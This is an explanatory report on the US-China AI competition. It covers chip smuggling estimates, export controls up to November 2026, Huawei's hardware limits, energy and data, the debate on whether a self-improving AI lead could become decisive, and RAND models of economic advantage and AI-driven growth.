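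Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up the chips reported in indictments and the press as missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for undetected cases. It also estimated sales on China's grey market by multiplying the number of dealers by what each probably sold. Combining the two gave an estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because no one knows what share of smuggling is caught.

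### Export controls up to November 2026

The United States first restricted particular Chinese companies and chipmaking equipment, then in October 2022 extended its controls to all AI chips above certain performance limits. It tightened these controls a year later and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted the restriction in July. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review licence applications for the more powerful H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

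Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers asked the US Commerce Department for permission to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and it approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Many of the approved chips never shipped because Beijing had told Chinese companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry. China's chip shortage is therefore partly a result of its own policy.

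On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a much stricter rule, which took effect three days later. It has three main parts:

- **Renting.** Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.
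- **Smuggling.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
- **Manufacturing.** Foreign factories can no longer decide for themselves whether they may make advanced chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments while they wait for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

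ChinaTalk expects the rule on renting to delay the growth of China's frontier compute by about six months, depending on how much rented compute it stops. But the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos people see. The largest rental sites, in the Malaysian state of Johor, belong to a company that gets 69 percent of its revenue from what is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could in principle move their work from Malaysia to Virginia. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, discusses this problem in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

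A six-month delay in compute sets models back by less than six months, because better algorithms make up much of the loss. If the rule deprived China of a third of its compute, China would need ln 1.5 / ln 2.6 years, or about five months, to replace those chips at the growth rates used earlier. Its models would fall back by only ln 1.5 / ln 15.6 years, or less than two months.

Some companies would suffer much more than average. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute, as Lin reports. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance seem to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and should cope better.

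There is good evidence that export controls restrict China's supply of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's when it couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

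The evidence that controls have widened the gap in models is much weaker. The American share of new compute has risen from about 60 percent to 78 percent since 2024, but Chinese models were about as far behind in December 2026 as they had been on average since 2023. The effect may be delayed, since companies need time to turn new chips into better models. The controls may also have kept China from catching up. The November rule should make their effect clearer during 2027 if the Commerce Department enforces it.

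### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

Export controls will work for longer if China can't replace the chips they block. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old. On paper, Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

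Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Of the 1.5 million it will probably produce in 2026, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The others will depend on slower memory, smuggled parts or a stockpile of foreign memory that will probably run out during the year. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get in China, it would reach only 11 percent.

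Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and the company plans systems of 8,192. Chips in such a large system can't all communicate at full speed, so its performance depends heavily on the task and the software. Huawei's software could improve quickly now that export controls are pushing Chinese laboratories to use it and report its faults.

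Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China. It forecasts that Chinese AI processors will stop depending on foreign technology in 2027 or 2028, and reports that Huawei's revenue from them rose almost 14-fold in nine quarters. The two forecasts may not conflict, because China could become self-sufficient in AI chips and still make far fewer of them than Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about half to four-fifths of what Nvidia is producing in 2026. This hardware lag is much longer than the lag in models, but it is not permanent.

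### What the United States depends on

The American lead in compute depends on other countries. If war or a blockade stopped exports from Taiwan, Nvidia could make very few chips. According to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, and Taiwan and Mexico were the key sources. ASML and SK Hynix could be almost as hard to replace as Taiwan's chipmakers. The export controls on China also work only as long as the governments of the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate.

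China would also lose from a crisis over Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain as the United States. The United States would keep the chips it had already installed. At its present rate of about a million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need more than a decade to produce as much computing power as the United States had at the end of 2025.

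China also controls some inputs, so American control of chips did not protect the United States from pressure further up the supply chain. When China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, Washington had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get those exports restarted, according to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as cited by SemiAnalysis.

Electricity is China's greatest advantage. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Much of this is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their full capacity, so the difference in electricity generated is smaller. Estimates of China's additions in 2025 range from 420 gigawatts in Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* to more than 540 in SAN's *The US is winning the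 AI race*.

More power stations are of little use to Chinese AI companies until they have more chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China could use its cheap energy to run four or ten times as many weaker chips, but China can't make that many. Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of the capacity of China's data centres by the end of 2026.

The United States' problem is electricity. Its data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use 426 in 2030. That increase equals about 28 gigawatts of constant power, about half of the 54 gigawatts of capacity that the country added in 2025. This looks manageable on a national scale, but new plants don't run at full capacity and may not be where the data centres are. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 49 gigawatts short by 2028, according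 to Heffernan. If power shortages delayed American construction for several years while Huawei solved its memory problem, the compute gap could shrink considerably.

### Data

In the late 2010s, many people expected data rather than chips to decide which country led in AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known case in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, where he compared China to Saudi Arabia, with data in place of oil. China had more internet users than any other country, and they used their phones to pay for meals, hail taxis and rent bicycles. Lee thought that the age of great discoveries in AI was largely over, and that the company with the most data would therefore build the best product. Whether he was right depends on the kind of data.

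Language models first learn from public text, mostly from the web. American and Chinese companies can both collect it, so it gives neither country a lasting lead. China's larger population hardly helps, because the open web has far more English text than Chinese.

Proprietary and state data, such as hospital records, factory logs and footage from police cameras, is harder for a rival to obtain and can be very valuable for a particular task. Footage from China's cameras, for example, probably helped its face-recognition companies. But being good at recognising faces doesn't make a model better at writing software, and American companies and agencies have large private collections of data of their own.

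Data from use consists of the questions people ask a model, the answers they reject and the tasks they ask it to do. American companies are ahead in this kind of data because they serve customers worldwide, even though Lee's argument should apply best to it. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers also lose some of this data when they publish their models, because people can then run copies on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they do.

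Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, weakens Lee's argument most. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of mathematics or programming problems, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts. The amount of such data depends on chips and the model's quality, not on a country's population, so the leader in compute can make more of it. A follower can get some of it from the leader's model through distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, which suggests that Alibaba found an American model's answers worth collecting despite all the Chinese data it already had.

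So far, Lee's prediction has failed for language models. It could still come true for robots, which have no equivalent of the web to learn from when it comes to handling objects. Wang notes that some Chinese researchers believe combining AI with robotics is a better route to general intelligence than concentrating on better models. If they are right, China's lead in industrial robots could give it data that American companies would find hard to get any other way.

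## Whether an AI lead can feed on itself

The American lead in AI models is only about half a year, but that estimate comes from years when human researchers largely set the pace. If AI systems took over improving AI, the technology could advance much more in half a year, and the leader could use its better AI to pull further ahead. This is the best argument for being first, because it could hold even if a rival copies quickly.

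### The power to dominate the world

An AI lead that fed on itself could give the leader what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning the power to dominate the world completely. A leader might have this power and never use it. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to the book for an online reading group, summarises how Bostrom thinks the advantage could arise. In some past technology races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in less time than that, the first project could make that jump before the second had got far.

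The statistician I. J. Good explained in 1965 why this might happen so fast. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom turned the idea into a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

When an AI supplies the effort to improve itself, that effort grows as the AI improves. Improvement then accelerates, unless each further step becomes harder at least as quickly. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper that disputes Bostrom's argument, objects that he never gives a measurable definition of intelligence. Without a unit of measurement, it is hard to tell whether the effort or the difficulty would grow faster.

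In a dissent for the same reading guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread, because a small group earns more by selling an invention than by hoarding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

A state would need much less. A country that already produced a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple it to match all the others combined, if theirs stayed the same. Christiano's objection is therefore much stronger against a company that wants to rule the world than against the United States or China.

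### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a lead of months could be enough in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, according to Lawfare. His argument has five steps, and most of the detail is in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*:

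1. AI becomes able to do the whole job of an AI researcher, which is to read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. All of this happens on computers, so it doesn't have to wait for better robots. Aschenbrenner thought AI could reach this point by the end of 2027.
2. The leading company runs a huge number of copies. He estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, whereas a leading laboratory had a few hundred people.
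3. Research speeds up at least tenfold. Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, so ten years of progress in one would make them about 100,000 times as efficient. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a clever high-school student.
4. The resulting superintelligence speeds up other research in the same way. It solves robotics, invents weapons and runs factories that build more factories, and the economy grows by 30 percent a year or more.
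5. The country with this technology can defeat any country without it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had a lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years in military technology. It destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31.

Situational Awareness says that if the intelligence explosion is rapid, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". Elsewhere it refers to a lead of one to three years. The difference matters because the American lead in models is a matter of months.

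Some steps are also less secure than others. The first three concern a single industry that already runs on computers. The fourth requires factories, materials and tests in the physical world, and Aschenbrenner accepts that robots might delay it by a few years. The fifth is an analogy with a war against a country that had no nuclear weapons, although he expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons too.

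Aschenbrenner himself identifies two ways to lose the lead, theft and caution. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. He also wants the leader to be able to pause for perhaps six months partway through to make sure the AI is safe, which would use up all of a six-month lead.

### Six months at ten times the speed

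If AI research became ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years did before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers the same speedup over a full year, which would bring a decade of progress, and suggests that the first mover's advantage might then last for years or even indefinitely.

But a follower can speed up too. Suppose the leader automates its research today, and a follower six months behind does the same when it reaches that point. Suppose also that progress hits a limit after 20 years' worth of advances. The table measures both countries in years of progress at the old pace, starting from where the leader is now.

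| Months from now | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, the gap in capability grows tenfold within six months, stays that size for a year and a half, and then closes, though the follower is never more than six months behind. The leader is far ahead for about two years, and its advantage lasts longer only if it uses that time, for example to build weapons or factories or to sabotage its rival.

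Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, at first overlooked the difference between these two kinds of gap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that even a fairly gradual speed-up could give one project control of the world. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to dominate during the industrial revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are common.

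In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called this a big mistake. He compared the leader and the follower to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead then becomes almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years was in the twentieth century.

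Kokotajlo still thought that a company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years. He also reported that Christiano considered such an advantage plausible for major nations. When a reader asked whether the lead in ideas might matter more than the lead in time, Kokotajlo allowed that it might. In a war it probably would, since the outcome depends on the weapons each side has at the time, not on when the loser would have caught up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a large enough lead in capability could be decisive, but doubts that anyone will get one.

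The comparison with identical cars also understates the leader's advantage. American companies have many times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so they could run more automated researchers and more experiments. If the follower's research sped up fivefold while the leader's sped up tenfold, the follower would be a year behind by the time it had made five years' worth of progress, and a year and a half behind after ten.

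An AI lead can feed on itself only if the leader keeps its discoveries secret. By the formula used earlier for the compute gap, a 16-fold American advantage in computing power is worth about 12 months at the present pace of progress. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and the improvements reached China immediately, the same advantage would be worth ln 16 / (10 × ln 6 + ln 2.6) years, or less than two months.

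### RAND's model of a widening lead

A lead might also grow through ordinary economic forces, with or without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study by an economist at the American research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to find out when this would happen. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The lead is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political power.

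The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The gap in technology, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The gap in deployment, z, is how much more the leader uses AI across its economy. The gap in hardware, h, is how many more chips, data centres and power stations it has. All are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. After an initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year according to three equations:

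dx/dt = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λ₃h + μy

The three λ terms describe how each gap feeds back on itself. A negative λ₁ means that the follower closes the technology gap by copying, and a positive one means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The other terms connect the gaps to one another. AI's makers learn how to improve it when it is widely used (β), better AI attracts more use (ρ), a richer country can build more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware holds back deployment (τ). The income gap, y, equals x + z when investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful.

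In these equations, a lead can keep growing in three ways. The first is an intelligence explosion, defined here as a positive λ₁. The gap then grows whatever the other values are, because Sytsma assumes that no other force is strong enough to stop it.

The second is a *development flywheel*, in which more use leads to better AI and better AI leads to more use. In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, the gap grows if the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates (βρ > λ₁λ₂).

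Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at a rate of 0.14 a year, halving every five years. The product of the decay rates is 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, less than the decay product, so the lead fades. Starting from equal gaps, the net rate is 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04 a year, and the lead halves in ln 2 / 0.04, or about 17 years. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, above the decay product, so the lead grows by 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.06 a year and doubles in about 12 years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a country that starts with twice its rival's income would have four times as much after about 12 years and a hundred times as much after about 32.

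The third way applies when hardware is scarce. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more and earn more. If investment adjusts quickly, the gap grows when βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If both decay rates are again 0.14 and μ is 0.05, β must exceed roughly 0.53. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader that is rich enough to buy the chips.

The second and third routes don't necessarily favour the country with the best models. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar concern that, during rapid industrial growth, authoritarian countries might expand faster because they can save and reinvest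 more of their output or ignore environmental rules.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these feedbacks, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The lead faded in roughly 20 percent of runs. In the rest it grew slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

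Of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware produced another 80, and the development flywheel produced two. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62 percent of the runs (roughly 2,500 of 4,000) assumed self-improving AI from the start. The leader became a hundred times as rich in about 78 percent of those runs and 5 percent of the others. Someone who thought this kind of self-improvement had a 10 percent chance of happening could use the same simulations to put the chance of a hundredfold gap at 0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 12 percent.

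Other ranges also make a growing lead more likely. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them. At the midpoints, their product is 0.25, more than 12 times the threshold in the example above. The head starts could also be large. At the top of the range, a two-year head start would put the leader seven times ahead in technology, deployment and hardware before any feedback was counted.

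The highest value of λ₁ is based on a Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers whether AI could improve rapidly through better software alone. Sytsma takes a speed-up of three to six times from the paper, uses four, and assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress stays out of the follower's reach. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But the calculation gives the amount that progress would add to the gap each year, whereas the model treats it as the rate at which the gap compounds.

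The model also assumes that the feedbacks never change. With λ₁ at 0.5 and no other feedback, a 10 percent lead in technology would grow within 20 years into a ratio with more than 900 digits, which is impossible for any real technology. Sytsma acknowledges that catching up probably becomes easier as the gap widens, in which case the gap would level off at a very large size. His results are more useful for showing whether a lead would start to grow than for showing how big it would get.

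Another important assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so the leader can always raise output by adding more AI and never has to wait for a job that only people can do. Sytsma shows in an appendix that a lead can still become decisive without this assumption, but extra AI adds less while human work remains important. He also leaves out alliances and assumes that the AI stays under its owner's control.

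Sytsma then tested two responses a follower could make once the leader was five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* means restricting the leader's access to chips, supplies and infrastructure. *Ecosystem containment* means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap in runs where the gap would otherwise have grown that large.

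| Follower's response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped. With self-improving AI, strong denial worked in about a quarter of the runs if the follower began soon enough. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this fits the runs with self-improving AI better than those without it. In the latter, a follower that waited for the fivefold gap could still raise its success rate from 30 to 93 percent by acting more forcefully. Those percentages come from only about 80 runs.

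China, today's follower, would probably also struggle to carry out strong denial. It could withhold rare earths, but the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain. American export controls are denial by the leader. Sytsma did not test this case, but it would presumably make the gap grow faster.

### Whether AI research can speed up that much

Both Aschenbrenner's argument and most of the large gaps in Sytsma's simulations depend on AI improving itself. The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who doubt that it could do so explosively, because good ideas become harder to find and one slow step can hold up a whole process. Aschenbrenner thinks neither problem is likely to prevent a tenfold speed-up.

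He regards computing power as the most important limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million extra researchers would share the same chips. His friend James Bradbury asked him why the tens of thousands of researchers in universities contribute so little to the frontier if more researchers would speed up progress so much. Bradbury's own answer was that they don't have enough chips.

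Aschenbrenner replies that most academics have worked on other problems and don't know the labs' methods. He adds that automated researchers could choose better experiments, test more ideas on small models and avoid wasting chips on programs with bugs. Colleagues told him that avoiding such waste could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Their estimate makes a substantial speed-up plausible, but it is informal, comes from only a few people and is the main support for the figure of ten.

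Work that AI can't do would be another limit. If AI did 70 percent of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 30 percent at their old speed, the project would go about 3.3 times as fast (1 / 0.3). A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90 percent of the work. Aschenbrenner agreed that the last part could be hard to automate, and expected this to cause a delay of a couple of years. In his timetable, research runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029.

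The last problem is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In response, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms became about 100 times as efficient over four years, while the number of researchers at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. He reasons that if a hundredfold improvement in AI could supply a hundred times as much research, and the next hundredfold improvement needed only ten times as much, progress would keep accelerating.

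However, this calculation assumes that the researchers produced all of the progress. Laboratories also acquired far more chips in those years, which let them run more and larger experiments. Even at the recent growth rate of the world's AI compute, 2.6-fold a year, the supply would grow about 46-fold in four years. An intelligence explosion that lasted a year would happen without most of that growth. Aschenbrenner's fallback argument is that a millionfold increase in researchers would bring a large burst of progress even if it later fizzled out. One burst might be enough for a country to dominate others if its rivals didn't have a similar one soon afterwards.

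### The evidence by the end of 2026

The people who build AI are taking self-improvement seriously. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had left to lead work on it at OpenAI. Richard Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. Discovery Loop planned to use its automated research system first on the design of its own AI, with money and computing power from Google. These moves show that informed people are willing to bet on self-improvement, but investors have often funded projects that failed.

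A better test is whether AI is improving faster. On Epoch AI's index, progress has been more than twice as fast since September 2024 as before, roughly the speed-up Aschenbrenner expected from early research assistants. But the faster pace began when companies started training models to reason at length, and they were also buying far more chips, so the index can't show how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research.

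The index does fit Kokotajlo's picture of the two cars. The same time lag now means a larger capability gap, but the lag has not grown. This may be because AI still does too little of the research to lengthen it, or because Chinese companies also have AI assistants and can learn from American models. If only the first explanation is right, the lag should start to grow as AI does more of the research.

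In a 2023 fundraising document, Anthropic told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Amadori and colleagues, citing TechCrunch's report, note that the document described Anthropic's planned model as an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". Anthropic therefore seems to have had something like a self-reinforcing lead in mind, but it also had an obvious interest in telling investors that latecomers would be shut out.

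So far no company has pulled far ahead of the others. OpenAI and Google repeatedly traded the record on Epoch AI's index in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. Chinese developers have stayed about as far behind as before. But the same three American companies are still in front, and no Chinese company has taken the lead.

The forecast covers the years after 2026, so it could still come true. If one of the three automates its research during 2027 and keeps the results to itself, the others may be unable to catch up. But the makers of the best models are entering that period without an unusually long lead over their Chinese rivals.

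## From AI models to economic strength

A better model doesn't make a country much richer until people use it to get more done. If that takes decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies, a six-month lead in models will hardly affect which economy is larger. If AI can do whole jobs without people, the gains could come much sooner, and they would depend heavily on who has the chips to run it.

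### From a better model to higher output

Getting access to a model is the easiest step, at least in countries with good internet connections. In a Goldman Sachs survey of American small-business owners who had been through its training programme, 73 percent of AI users paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

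Firms take longer to make AI part of their routine. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025. Of those firms, 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and only 7 percent significantly. The firms most often blamed a lack of skills. Some may also hold off because the technology is changing quickly.

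Reorganising work around AI is harder still. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of the businesses used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Law and regulation can delay this even where the technology works well. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of medical images, which AI reads more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to rely on it must deal with rules on medical devices, malpractice and insurance payments, and nobody has settled who pays if the software misses a tumour.

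The last step is higher productivity, and so far firms report little of it. Researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI between November 2025 and January 2026, as Rai reports in *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent had seen no effect on labour productivity in the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29 percent. The executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Their answers predate the much stronger models of 2026, so the gains may already be larger.

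AI has raised productivity by 14 to 50 percent on particular tasks in customer support, software development and marketing, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index. Economists estimate smaller gains for the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, expects AI to affect only about 5 percent of output. If he is right, gains of 14 to 50 percent on that share would make the economy only 0.7 to 2.5 percent larger.

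### What faster growth would be worth

Small differences in growth compound. If AI makes an economy grow 1 percentage point a year faster, after ten years the economy will be about 10 percent larger than it would have been (1.01¹⁰ = 1.10). An extra 3 points a year would make it 34 percent larger after ten years and 81 percent larger after twenty.

Even a country whose economy grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's would take decades to become dominant. If it started with a quarter of the world's output, it would need about 37 years to match all other countries combined, or 110 years if it grew only 1 point faster.

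AI's effect on national power depends on how much more it adds to one country's growth than to another's. If AI adds 1.5 points a year to American growth and 1.2 points to Chinese growth, both countries become much richer, but after ten years AI has raised American output relative to China's by only 3 percent.

Most published estimates compare an economy with AI to the same economy without it. The table draws on the CFR and AI Frontiers articles and on a list in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). It also includes a RAND estimate from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which compares two kinds of AI. Some estimates are for productivity and others for output, but the third column treats them all as extra output growth.

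| Estimate | Extra growth a year, in points | Economy larger after ten years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% | CFR |
| OECD | about 0.5 | 5% | AI Frontiers |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 16% | AI Frontiers |
| Anthropic, for the models of late 2025 | 1.8 | 20% | CFR |
| RAND, autonomous AI compared with AI tools (median) | 2.6 | 29% | Sytsma |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | 32% | Cunningham |

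Some scenarios go far beyond the figures in the table. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has modelled cases in which output grows by 18 percent a year. That is more than 200 times Acemoglu's figure when both are expressed as annual rates. AI Frontiers puts the ratio at 25, but it compares Korinek's growth in one year with Acemoglu's gain over ten.

The estimates differ this much partly because economists disagree about which work AI can do. Acemoglu thinks AI learns easily where success is simple to measure, as in computing a tax return, but not where success depends on context, as in teaching teenagers or hiring staff. As AI takes over the easy tasks, people move into the hard ones, and average productivity barely changes. Korinek thinks tasks differ only in how difficult they are, so AI will learn the hard ones as it improves. Economists also disagree about how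 much regulation and habit will slow adoption, and about whether AI will produce new ideas. If it doesn't, it will probably give countries a one-time gain in income, as electricity did, and growth will then return to its old rate.

In Sytsma's RAND study, economic growth depends heavily on whether AI replaces workers. In his "Tool World", AI helps people but never replaces them, and annual growth is only 0.2 percentage points above its normal rate. In "Agent World", AI can do any job by itself, and people can make as many copies of it as their computing power allows.

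In simulations of 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. But over 20 years, the average gap would make it only about 2.1 times as large, and the median gap about 1.7 times. The higher figure seems to reflect a few runs with explosive growth. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound because he assumes that the AI is safe and that the transition costs little.

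The results depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power could run and how much the economy invested in it. Under these conditions, the American lead in chips would act like a much larger workforce, and a country that caught up on models but had few chips would gain far less.

Most economists expect something closer to Tool World. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists and AI experts expected growth to stay close to its present rate. Even when asked to assume extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030, they predicted annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

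### Who uses AI

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States range from 17 to 78 percent because surveys count different things. The lowest figures come from the government's survey of businesses, in which 17 to 20 percent used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures count a corner shop and a large bank equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that the share was 32 percent when weighted by number of employees, and that 57 percent of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as marketing.

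Workers report more AI use than businesses do. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The 78 percent figure comes from the survey of executives that Rai describes, which counted any firm that used at least one AI technology.

China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, just over half its population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Six months earlier, 42.8 percent of China's population used generative AI, compared with 54.6 percent of working-age Americans, according to China Innovation Watch. The Chinese figure includes children and old people, so the gap among working-age people was probably smaller.

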